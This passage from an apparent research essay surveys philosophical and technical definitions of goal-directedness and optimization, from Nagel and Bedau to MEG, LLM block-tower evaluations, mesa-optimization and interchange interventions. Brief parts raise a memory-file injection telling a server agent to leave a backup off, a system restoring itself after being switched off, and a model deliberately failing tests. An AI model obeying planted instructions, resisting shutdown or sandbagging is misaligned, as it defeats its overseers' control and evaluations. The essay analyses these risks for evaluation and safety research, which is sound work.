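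Bedau considers six ways of making this precise and finds that none works. If the system needs only two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because the temperature changes its length and gravity doesn't determine the temperature. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum above a magnet qualifies. If those forces must also be coordinated, the pendulum above the magnet no longer qualifies, but neither do the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood and not to each other.

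We might require the disturbance to be independent of the compensation. In a working system the two are never independent, because the compensation has to match the disturbance, so Nagel made an exception for a match that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If we disconnect the governor from the engine, any spread of the arms is compatible with any speed. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl. If we smash the bowl, nothing brings the marble back, so that match also depended on how the parts were put together.

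The last reading requires the link between disturbance and compensation to be complex and indirect. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum that hangs from a balloon by a rubber band whose length changes with the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum meets the requirement but still has no goal.

Nagel's condition also depends on what people know, because he counted variables as independent if no known law connects them. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*, reports that Nagel accepted this as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had noted that people once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and stopped thinking so as physics improved. Two laboratories could therefore agree on all five choices in the frame and still disagree about whether a system has a goal, if only one of them knows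 a law connecting its variables.

Bedau concludes that the pendulum has no goal because its movements benefit nothing, not because it is too simple. He imagines a creature that keeps its balance with an organ made of a marble in a bowl. The marble moves exactly as it would in a kitchen bowl, but its movements benefit the creature and so contribute to a goal. If he is right, no list of disturbances could distinguish this marble from the one in the kitchen, because both react to every push in the same way. His proposal is less useful to a developer, who would want to know about a machine that steers towards some outcome even if the outcome benefits nobody.

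### A ball, and a ball with a robot

Flint counts the ball in a valley as an optimizing system and grades such systems by their robustness and retargetability. A system is more robust if it can withstand more kinds of disturbance, and larger ones. It is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target that it would reach just as well.

Suppose a robot stands in the valley with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If someone puts a fence across the slope, the ball would stop there without the robot, but the robot lifts it over. The system with the robot is therefore more robust to this disturbance, but it is also easier to break. Flipping a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it, or reverse its goal so that it carries the ball to the highest point instead.

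That reversal makes the system retargetable. No microscopic change will make a ball roll somewhere else. Flint places a tree between these two cases, because changing the shape of its leaves would require changing the DNA in all its cells at once. Retargetability keeps part of Nagel's idea that the response to a disturbance could have been different, but it is a matter of degree, depending on how small a change would make the response different.

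### How the ranking reverses

Flint says that the robot makes the system more robust, but whether it does so overall depends on the tests. Suppose the ball alone recovers from 100% of pushes and gets past 0% of barriers. The robot is a little clumsy and sometimes knocks the ball out of the valley, so the system with the robot survives 95% of pushes and 90% of barriers. If w is the share of tests that are pushes, the average scores are

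ball alone: w

ball with robot: 0.95w + 0.90(1 − w) = 0.90 + 0.05w.

With 99 pushes for every barrier, the ball scores 0.99 and the robot about 0.95. With equal numbers of each, the robot scores 0.925 and the ball 0.5. The scores are equal when w is 18/19, so the ball ranks higher whenever pushes outnumber barriers by more than 18 to 1. That may well be the right ranking for a valley where the wind blows every day and nobody builds fences.

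We could add a third kind of test that flips one of the bits storing the robot's goal. (Flips that only switch the robot off would often do no harm, because gravity would still bring the ball down.) Suppose the system with the robot survives 10% of these flips. The ball alone has no bits to flip, so we could either count it as surviving every time or leave this test out of its score.

| Tests | Ball alone | Ball with robot |
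|---|---|---|
| 99% pushes, 1% barriers | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Half pushes, half barriers | 0.50 | 0.925 |
| One third each, ball survives all bit-flips | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| One third each, bit-flips left out for the ball | 0.50 | 0.65 |

If we give each kind of disturbance equal weight, the scores depend on how we sort disturbances into kinds. If wooden, stone and wire fences count as three kinds and pushes as one, barriers get three quarters of the weight. Adding disturbances that affect neither system also raises both scores. Suppose 98 of 100 tests consist of rearranging rocks on a planet 20 light-years away, and the other two are a push and a barrier. The ball then scores 0.99 and the system with the robot 0.9985, so both look almost perfectly robust.

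One way to avoid weights is to rank one system above another only if it does at least as well on every kind of test and better on at least one. This seems the safest use of such results, but it often gives no ranking. The ball is better against pushes and the robot against barriers, so neither ranks above the other. Scoring each system by its worst result also avoids weights, and favours the robot in all the cases above. But the choice of tests then matters even more, since one test that every system fails, such as filling the valley with concrete, would reduce every score to zero.

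### Disturbances that might count for more

Some people have suggested that certain disturbances matter more than others. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a narrow range of circumstances, while the superintelligent one stays on in all of those and many more, including some where people try to remove it. Armstrong suggested that this distinguishes a genuine optimizer.

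His example needs no weights because he stipulates that the superintelligent cap survives everything the ordinary one does. Real machines rarely survive everything a passive object does. For example, a plain plastic cap will survive a power cut that stops the manufacturing arms. Requiring a system to withstand a wide range of circumstances also won't exclude every passive object, since a metal bar returns to an even temperature after almost any heating that doesn't melt it.

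Hostile environments are a better test in one way, because an opponent can look for a barrier that a simple mechanism cannot get around. But the result depends on the opponent, because a robot might get past fences built by a child and still fail against an engineer who knows which bit to flip. The word "hostile" does not specify the opponent's knowledge and tools, but we can include them in the frame.

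Another proposal is to disturb only the thing being optimized, not whatever does the optimizing. In the example, this would exclude the bit-flips and restore the robot's lead of 0.925 to 0.5 when pushes and barriers have equal weight. A stronger version also requires an optimizer to be fragile when someone interferes with it directly, so the well-built AI that keeps working after a server fails would not count as an optimizer.

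The weaker version allows such an AI but doesn't cover how it responds to damage to itself. This is a serious omission because a developer may especially want to know whether a system will restore itself after she switches part of it off. She won't learn this from tests that move the vase but never disturb the robot.

Research on animals suggests a different kind of test, which a system passes by changing its behaviour. Okasha describes two criteria that the psychologist Anthony Dickinson set out in 2001. For the first, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then use conditioning to make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson counts its behaviour as habitual, not goal-directed. To count as goal-directed, the rat must also be able to learn that a different action has started to produce the food. Okasha considers the second criterion too strict, since an animal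 might act on beliefs and desires without being able to learn what each of its actions causes.

Persistence is evidence of a goal only when the disturbance leaves the goal in place. A rat that passes the first test stops pressing the lever, so an experimenter who measured only how persistently each rat pressed would rank the rat with the habit above it.

### Robust patterns in the Game of Life

In 2021 Victoria Krakovna, Ramana Kumar and others tried to define Flint's two measures exactly in Conway's Game of Life, a simulation on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell stays alive if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The rules don't divide the cells into an agent and its environment, so the researchers had to add that division.

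They treat the agent as a finite pattern p and each possible environment as a context c. They put the pattern into the context by replacing the cells in a chosen region, normally the pattern's live cells and a border one cell wide. If P is a set of target states and C a set of contexts, then

p is robust for P within C if, for every c in C, the process starting from p in c reaches P.

The pattern has to succeed in every context, so there are no weights to choose, and the result depends on C instead. The context also includes disturbances during the process, such as a moving pattern that starts far away and hits p after 100 steps. This restricts the tests to things that can happen within the simulated world, though the researchers think there are probably outside interventions it cannot represent.

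One of the well-known patterns they tried the definition on is the block, a square of four live cells that never changes, which they compare to a bottle cap. If we delete one of its cells, it comes back at the next step because it has three live neighbours. But a single live cell placed next to the block can destroy it. The block is therefore robust if C contains only such deletions, but not if C also contains additions.

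An eater is a pattern that destroys certain incoming patterns and then returns to its original shape, much as a ball returns to the bottom of a valley. The researchers first said it could withstand any approaching spaceship, or moving pattern. A reader pointed out that an eater can only withstand gliders, a small kind of spaceship, that arrive along a particular diagonal. Another reader mentioned an eater that can withstand gliders on four neighbouring diagonals, and said that nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to an arbitrary single cell.

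Krakovna, Kumar and their colleagues at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, since small groups of live cells die out and leave it empty again. They changed their minds when they noticed that every finite pattern withstands the same groups of cells if the cells are far enough away from it. This is the same problem as the rocks on the distant planet. The definition doesn't rule it out, so C has to contain disturbances that reach the pattern.

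"Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life" calls a pattern retargetable for a set of goals if a small change can make it robust for any one of them within the same set of contexts. For example, rotating a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, makes it fire into a different quarter of the grid. Changing the input of a general-purpose computer built in the Game of Life can likewise change its goal. But an environment that changes the input also changes the goal, so the computer isn't robust to such environments. The paper suggests that robustness and retargetability may often conflict in this way, and it leaves open how to measure the size of a change, a target or a set of contexts.

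### Test sets as perturbation classes

An evaluator runs an AI system on a set of tests and counts how often it behaves as required. The tests are the perturbation class, and the proportion of each kind of test is its weight. If only 1% of the tests include a barrier, the ball could pass 99% of them despite failing every time it meets a barrier.

In Menon and colleagues' stock-market experiments, Qwen3-235B would look reliable on a test set containing only news and emails but unreliable on one containing only records inherited from a drifted model. GPT-5.1 withstood both, so it does at least as well as Qwen3-235B on any mix of the two, which is more informative than a single average. Even "inherited records" is too broad a category, because nearly all the models recovered from them in the emergency-room task.

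Tests also have to separate outcomes that usually go together. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth over the day, which affects both the light they get and, in Wright's account, their oxygen supply. Natural changes in sunlight alter both, so we can't use them to tell which one the plankton are tracking. Artificial lamps can change the light alone, and the plankton follow the light. Okasha notes that Wright's biology is not quite right, and that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators. Similarly, if a trading agent's low-emission stocks are always the most profitable ones, we can't tell whether it is selecting stocks for low emissions or for profit, however many market crashes we test it on.

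For the agent that looks after a server, it isn't clear which changes are disturbances. If an intruder adds a line to the agent's memory file telling it to leave the backup off, the company wants the agent to ignore the line and keep the backup running, but if the company adds the same line, it wants the agent to obey. The agent should be robust to the first edit and retargetable by the second, although both put the same words in the file. To distinguish the two cases, a test must also record who made the edit, and the agent needs some way to find out.

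## Definitions based on how well a goal predicts behaviour

An engineer who has never read the server agent's code can still predict that the backup will be running by morning by supposing that the agent wants to keep it running. On Dennett's account, the agent has that goal if enough predictions of this kind succeed. He called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which one predicts from the laws of physics and a thing's make-up, and the design stance, in which one assumes that a thing will work as its designer intended.

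Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that goals defined this way are more than a convenience for whoever is predicting. He held that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than an item-by-item list. His example was a picture of black and white stripes with some of the dots flipped at random. Suppose there are 900 dots, which take 900 bits to list in full. If 1% of them are flipped, one can describe the stripes in a few words and identify the exceptions in about 70 bits. The exceptions take about 420 bits if 10% are flipped and about 900 if half are, at which point describing the stripes saves nothing.

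The saving exists even if nobody has noticed the stripes. Likewise, a mouse's goal is a real pattern if "it heads for the cheese", together with a list of its mistakes, is shorter than a list of its movements. Dennett also allowed that two people could find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one with fewer exceptions, and neither would be wrong.

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks that Dennett's account still makes agency depend too much on the interpreter. He treats successful prediction as evidence that a system is an agent, just as the success of explanations that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. This makes agency independent of any interpreter, but it means that a system could pass every test of prediction and still not be an agent.

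### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation, starting from informal examples. Newton's laws describe a falling stone better than saying it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but a mechanical description of it would have to list a huge number of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

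The first kind of description treats the system as a device, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The right rule is unknown, so each possible rule gets a prior weight, and the weights add up to one. The probability D of the observed actions, if the system is a device, is the weighted average of the probabilities the rules give those actions.

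They then treat the system as an agent with a goal. For each possible goal, they work out which actions would achieve it best, and assume that the agent takes one of these with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake with probability ε. Averaging over all the goals and all the values of ε gives A, the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent. They give the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives

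P(agent | actions) = A / (A + D).

One test used a triangle that an experimenter steers around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts only to its own last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons.

| What the triangle does | Better description | Approximate odds |
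|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues say a simple reactive rule describes this better than the tempting explanation that the triangle wanted to avoid walls. However, none of their agents had the goal of avoiding walls, so the calculation couldn't have favoured that explanation.

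The choice of possible agents matters even more in a run where the triangle heads for one balloon, changes course before reaching it and goes to another. If every agent keeps a single goal, the odds favour a device over an agent by about a trillion to one. Orseau and colleagues then used a prior under which an agent can change its goal at step t with probability 1/(t + 1), and the same moves favoured an agent by about 700 trillion to one. Allowing for changes of goal is reasonable, since people often change their minds halfway. It also makes little difference for an agent that never switches, reducing the probability of its actions by a factor of at most 100 after 99 steps.

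Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer is observer-relative, and they describe their result as a subjective probability.

### Twelve bits against twenty

When there is no short list of possible rules and goals, one can give each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Suppose a cleaning robot always returns to its charger. Stating the goal "reach the charger" takes 12 bits, and stating a rule for following the walls that produces the same movements takes 20. If both predict every movement perfectly, the odds in favour of the goal are

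2⁻¹² / 2⁻²⁰ = 2⁸ = 256 to 1.

More data can change this only if the goal and the rule make different predictions. Suppose the robot sometimes reaches a corner from which two routes to the charger are equally short. The goal gives each route a probability of one half, while the rule correctly predicts which one the robot takes. Each such corner halves the odds in favour of the goal, so the odds are even after eight corners and favour the rule after nine.

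But these lengths depend on the description language. A language with a word for following walls but none for chargers might need 10 bits for the rule and 18 for the goal. The odds would then be 256 to 1 in favour of the rule, even though the movements are the same.

The goal's 12 bits also leave out the planning procedure needed to get from "reach the charger" to a series of turns. Orseau and colleagues noticed this problem for a prior that penalises long computations, and suggested counting the length of each goal twice to compensate, though there is no obvious reason to count it exactly twice. For the robot, this would make the goal 24 bits long and give odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the rule.

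### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, don't need a list of devices, because they measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For each level of success at a goal, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, this gives each action a probability proportional to

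e^(β × expected utility of the action),

where utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the standard of the goal. The parameter β sets the level of competence, from random choice at β = 0 to always choosing the best action as β goes to infinity. If the system has n possible actions and p is the predicted probability of the action it takes, then

MEG = the highest average of [ln p − ln(1/n)] for any β.

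The average is over what the system actually does, and a series of decisions adds up one such term for each.

In their example, cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. The best β is ln 2, which makes going towards the cheese four times as probable as going away, matching the observed 80%. The average of ln p is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

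Adding a constant to the utility, or multiplying it by any number except zero, leaves MEG unchanged. MEG is zero for random behaviour and for goals that the system cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, its MEG is at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. So if a system is steering towards an outcome next week, its effects on tomorrow's state should already provide evidence of this.

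MacDermott and colleagues tested a program that had to cross a windy grid of 40 squares without falling off a cliff. When it behaved optimally, the program scored 37.8 if the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 if the goal region was three squares long, because more behaviours do well at an easier goal. When they instead searched for the utility function that best predicted the program's behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 35. The program always went to the nearest part of the goal region, so it seemed to be aiming only for those squares.

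The measure has no prior over goals and doesn't depend on the length of their descriptions. Anyone who uses the same model of the mouse and the same utility gets 0.19, so the score is frame-dependent rather than observer-relative. But the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system whose actions follow a fixed rule gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, so MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would reveal little. If the evaluator leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be misleadingly low.

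### Ability and effort

MEG can give a low score to a system that tries hard and fails, as well as to one that doesn't try. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

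Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm and the model's abilities would allow one of 17 cm. If the model builds a tower of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block any number of times, with a typical error of 10% each time. In one task, the model has to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. In another, it is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also has to build those towers, with a 20% chance that any action fails. The fourth task is the same as the third, except that the model also has to measure the blocks. Every model did 30 runs of each task for each number of blocks.

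To estimate a model's abilities, Everitt and colleagues tested it separately on parts of each task, such as estimating the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had in the separate tests.

No model clearly made full use of its abilities in the two tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a worse tower than it could have. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than the others when it also had to choose them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really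 go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

Longer conversations don't seem to be the main reason, since Gemini models generally did better when Everitt and colleagues led them through the parts one by one in a single conversation than when they did the whole task on their own. Still, the method assumes that models try their hardest on the short tests. A model that was equally careless on those tests would appear less able than it is, so its score would be too high. The study also left out reasoning models because they kept inventing the simulation's replies, so its results may not apply to later systems.

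### One behaviour, many goals

Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard the models pursued the goal in the prompt. They point out that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short. A model that measures each block once may be pursuing a high tower carelessly or a short answer very effectively.

Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 how general this problem is. They divided a system into a reward, which gives a value to each outcome, and a planner, which turns a reward into behaviour. If a mouse always goes to the cheese, all these pairs fit:

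- The mouse likes cheese, and its planner chooses the best action.
- The mouse hates cheese, and its planner chooses the worst action.
- Every outcome has a reward of zero, and the planner goes to the cheese whatever the reward is.
- The mouse gets a reward for making exactly the movements it makes, and its planner chooses the best action.

Watching the mouse in more mazes won't distinguish between the pairs, because each can predict the same movements in every maze. The pair with zero reward fits any behaviour, since one can write the behaviour into the planner.

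Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity doesn't single out the true pair of planner and reward. Suppose the shortest program that produces the mouse's behaviour is 1,000 bits long. Any pair that fits the behaviour becomes such a program when combined with a 10-bit instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so the pair can't be shorter than 990 bits. The pair with zero reward needs the 1,000-bit program and perhaps another 10 bits for "ignore the reward", so it is at most 20 bits longer than the shortest possible pair. The true pair may be much longer, because it also has to specify how the behaviour divides into what the mouse wants and how it plans.

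MEG deals with some of these pairs. With zero reward, all behaviour does equally well, so the goal predicts no better than chance and scores zero. An evaluator can exclude a reward for particular movements by measuring goal-directedness only towards variables other than the system's own actions. But liking cheese and hating it get the same score, because multiplying the utility by −1 doesn't change MEG. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance. This amounts to assuming that systems usually get what they want, which seems safe for a mouse but less safe for a model that might fail a test on purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and that it can't come from observation alone.

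### Once the code is known

Filan's objection about systems that anyone can predict from their source code is a strong objection to Orseau and colleagues' calculation. An engineer who has read the cleaning robot's code already knows the wall-following rule, so for her the rule takes almost no bits to state, while the goal still takes 12. The odds change from 256 to 1 for the goal to 4,096 to 1 against it, although the robot is the same.

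Dennett could reply with an example from *True Believers*. He imagined Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone, including every finger movement of someone placing an order with a stockbroker. But he thought they would be missing something perfectly objective if they didn't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, someone with a chess program's code can compute its next move in any position. But she would have to simulate a great many games to discover that it beats nearly everyone, which the short description "it tries to win" conveys. List makes a similar point when he says that a correct description of an AI system's algorithm doesn't make a description of the system as an agent incorrect.

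This reply shows that the pattern still exists after someone learns the code, but it also means that a system can have a goal even when a better description is available. The same is true of MEG. The mouse's score would stay at 0.19 even if someone read its brain, because MEG compares the goal's predictions with random guessing, not with the best available prediction.

Without a better rival description, however, nothing excludes the ball in the bowl. Suppose the ball starts on the left or the right with equal probability, and we model it as "choosing" whether to move inwards or outwards. It always moves inwards, so it scores 0.69 for approaching the middle, the same as the perfect mouse. The ball would score zero if we said it had only one option, but if physics determines what the mouse does, the mouse has only one option in the same sense. List argues that mice and machines can have several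 options at the level at which we describe them as agents, but to use that argument here, we would already have to know that the mouse is an agent and the ball isn't.

### A mouse with no cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard claim that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they support this with cases meant to expose problems with MEG. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese. All strategies are then equally good, so they argue that wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and that any agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot influence.

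The formula gives a different result, a score of 0 for every possible behaviour. Both of the mouse's moves have the same expected utility, so the prediction is one half for each, whatever β is, and the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/2) = 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this but reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. However, they are equal only because none of them is goal-directed at all, on a scale that reaches 0.69 when there is cheese to find.

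The mouse may be interested in cheese even if its score is zero. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. One can test the mouse's interest by putting some cheese in the grid.

In their other case, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict depends on how we formalise the situation and on what it means to affect a utility. If the only state variable is whether the mouse ends up in the black hole, both moves have the same utility and the score is again zero. If the state variables also include how long the mouse survives, and it survives longer in one direction, the score can be positive.

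Everitt and colleagues' method seems to handle the black hole worse, although Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might do better. If every action gives the same result, the actual, random and best possible results are all equal, so the score is 0/0.

They also consider two mice that compete for one piece of cheese. If one mouse heads away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and they argue that this makes measurement intractable. An evaluator can avoid much of the difficulty by holding one mouse's behaviour fixed and treating it as part of the other's environment, but the resulting score applies only against that opponent. The score may also have a definite value even if it is too hard to calculate.

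Their remaining argument is that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. For example, "careless about towers" and "careful to be brief" both fit the model that measured every block only once. Two laboratories might reasonably prefer different interpretations, but if they use the same variables and candidate goals, they will still agree on whether the two interpretations predict equally well.

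## Definitions based on internal mechanism

A test based on prediction can give the ball in the bowl and a perfect mouse the same score because the score depends only on what each does. Filan thinks a definition of optimization should depend on how they do it. He regards agency as "a mechanical fact" about a system's workings. For example, he counts gradient ascent as optimization because he can tell from the procedure that each step improves the objective a little. If he is right, people should in principle be able to recognise an optimizer from its code, as he had hoped.

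### Search inside the system

The best-known definition of this kind, by Hubinger and colleagues, requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective. Planning programs qualify, and so do the learning algorithms that train neural networks, because they search through possible weights. A bottle cap doesn't qualify, because its designer, not the cap, searched among possible ways to close a bottle.

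Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a trained system uses in its own search its mesa-objective. They distinguish it from the behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from what the system does. Any system, even a brick, has a behavioural objective, but only a system that searches has a mesa-objective. In their example, a program learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. Seeking doors and seeking red things lead to the same moves in these mazes, so we can't tell which the program is doing by watching it there. If it contains a search, we could find out by looking at how it scores its plans, without testing it in a maze with a blue door.

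The definition may exclude too much. Nobody has found a part of the human brain that stores an explicit objective for the rest to maximize, so people might not qualify. Hubinger and colleagues do count people as optimizers, unlike plants, which they say only follow heuristics that evolution selected. But heuristics can direct behavior towards a goal just as well as search can. A small network that never searches could learn to go to the nearest key, and would then collect keys as if it were maximizing their number. Its developer would have much the same problem as with a network that planned to collect them. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the behavior that worries them, a system pushing consistently towards something unsafe.

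Still, the mechanism can matter a great deal. Suppose one program, a planner, searches for a route to the cheese in a maze of 100 squares. Another uses a table of 10,000 entries that lists the planner's move for each position of the mouse and the cheese. The two programs behave identically wherever the cheese is. But if someone adds a wall, the planner finds a way around it, while the table may send the mouse into it. A table that also covered 20 optional walls would need over 10 billion entries, so a machine that can handle all those mazes probably computes its moves instead of looking them up. It doesn't have to search, though, because following the smell of the cheese might work just as well.

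### Can a rock run a search?

These definitions assume that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system carries out. The philosopher Hilary Putnam challenged this assumption in *Representation and Reality* (1988), claiming that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton". A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Putnam used this claim to argue that having a mind can't just be a matter of running the right program, because a rock would then have a mind too.

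Suppose the automaton alternates between two states, A and B, for six steps. A rock's exact physical state keeps changing and never repeats, because light, heat and gravity from its surroundings affect it. We can call the states it passes through in six successive minutes r₁ to r₆. If we define "A" as "r₁ or r₃ or r₅" and "B" as "r₂ or r₄ or r₆", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, as the automaton does. The same method works for a longer program, such as one that searches for a chess move. Shagrir, in *computation implementation cognition*, compares this with John Searle's claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

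Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping covers only the states the rock went through, whereas an implementation must also follow the automaton's transition rules in situations that never occurred. The automaton moves to B whenever it is in A, but if someone had warmed the rock in the second minute, the rock would have entered a state that the mapping doesn't cover.

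This requirement is not enough by itself. Chalmers noticed that a rock with a clock and a dial could meet it for any automaton without inputs. The dial records the automaton's starting state and the clock records how many steps have passed, so each combination of the two can stand for the state the automaton should be in. He therefore also required the automaton's state to have several components, each matching a separate part of the physical system. An automaton with ten on-off components has 1,024 possible states, and each of the ten parts has to respond correctly to all of them. An ordinary rock is very unlikely to have ten parts that affect one another in this way.

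Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, namely that over a limited time any open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. That may be enough to challenge theories on which running a program produces a mind. It matters less for defining an optimizer, because a developer mostly wants to know what her system would do in situations that haven't come up yet.

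Shagrir raises the harder problem that one system can implement several automata at once. For example, a gate might have two input wires and one output wire, each at a low, medium or high voltage. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If only "high" counts as 1, the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes "and". If "medium" also counts as 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is, so the gate computes "or". Both descriptions hold for every possible input and assign the same separate wires to the same variables, so Chalmers's conditions give no reason to choose one over the other.

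His conditions don't exclude the ball in oil either. In suitable units, a round bowl has height V = x²/2 at position x, and its slope there is x. The ball's law of motion is then

dx/dt = −x = −dV/dx,

which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If we reshape the bowl, the ball finds the new lowest point, and the shape of the bowl and the position of the ball belong to separate parts of the system. As long as the boundary includes the bowl, the ball seems to be searching for the position with the lowest height. One could object that the bowl doesn't *represent* an objective but merely has a shape. That seems right, but it requires an account of representation, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't provide.

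### Matching any network to any algorithm

Neural network researchers face a practical version of Putnam's problem. To test whether a network uses a particular algorithm, they often use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, record some of its activations (the numbers its neurons pass on), and insert them while it processes another input. If those activations encode one of the algorithm's variables, the network's output should change in the same way the algorithm's output would if that variable's value were swapped.

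For example, suppose a network receives two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items are equal within both pairs or within neither. If only the second pair is equal, the correct answer is no. If some of the network's activations store whether the first pair is equal, replacing them with those from a run where it is equal should change the answer to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output.

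A variable is rarely in one neuron, so researchers use a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, in which each variable has its own place. They make the swap there and convert the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm matches any network under five assumptions:

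- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network already gives the right answers to the task.

Each input produces different activations in the network, so a complicated enough map can determine the input from its activations and assign the value the algorithm's variable would have. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm would give. The map itself then performs the algorithm's computation, regardless of what the network was computing.

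This is a serious problem for a definition based on search. Suppose one network solves mazes by planning and another by memorised responses, and both always make the same moves. If both satisfy the assumptions, then with unrestricted maps both match the planning algorithm perfectly. The mechanistic test then checks only whether the moves are right, which makes it a behavioural test.

Sutter and colleagues also tested how easy it is to find such maps. On the task with two pairs, linear maps, which here can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, did much worse in the network's third layer than in earlier ones. Flexible non-linear maps did almost perfectly in every layer, so the variables seemed easier to find in early layers only when the maps were linear. A flexible map reached over 80% even before training, when the network's weights were random.

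They then used Pythia, a family of language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical test, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm checks the order in which the names appear and uses it to pick one. Flexible maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

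Restricting the maps makes the test informative again. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps roughly followed its progress and matched nearly perfectly only at the end, while an eight-layer flexible map did so throughout. Testing the maps on new material also helps, because a flexible map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training examples.

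But Sutter and colleagues don't think linear maps are always the right choice. Other studies have found that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the maps may have computed part of the answer themselves. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to expect linear encoding. Otherwise, one has to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to do that.

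### Looking for goals in activations

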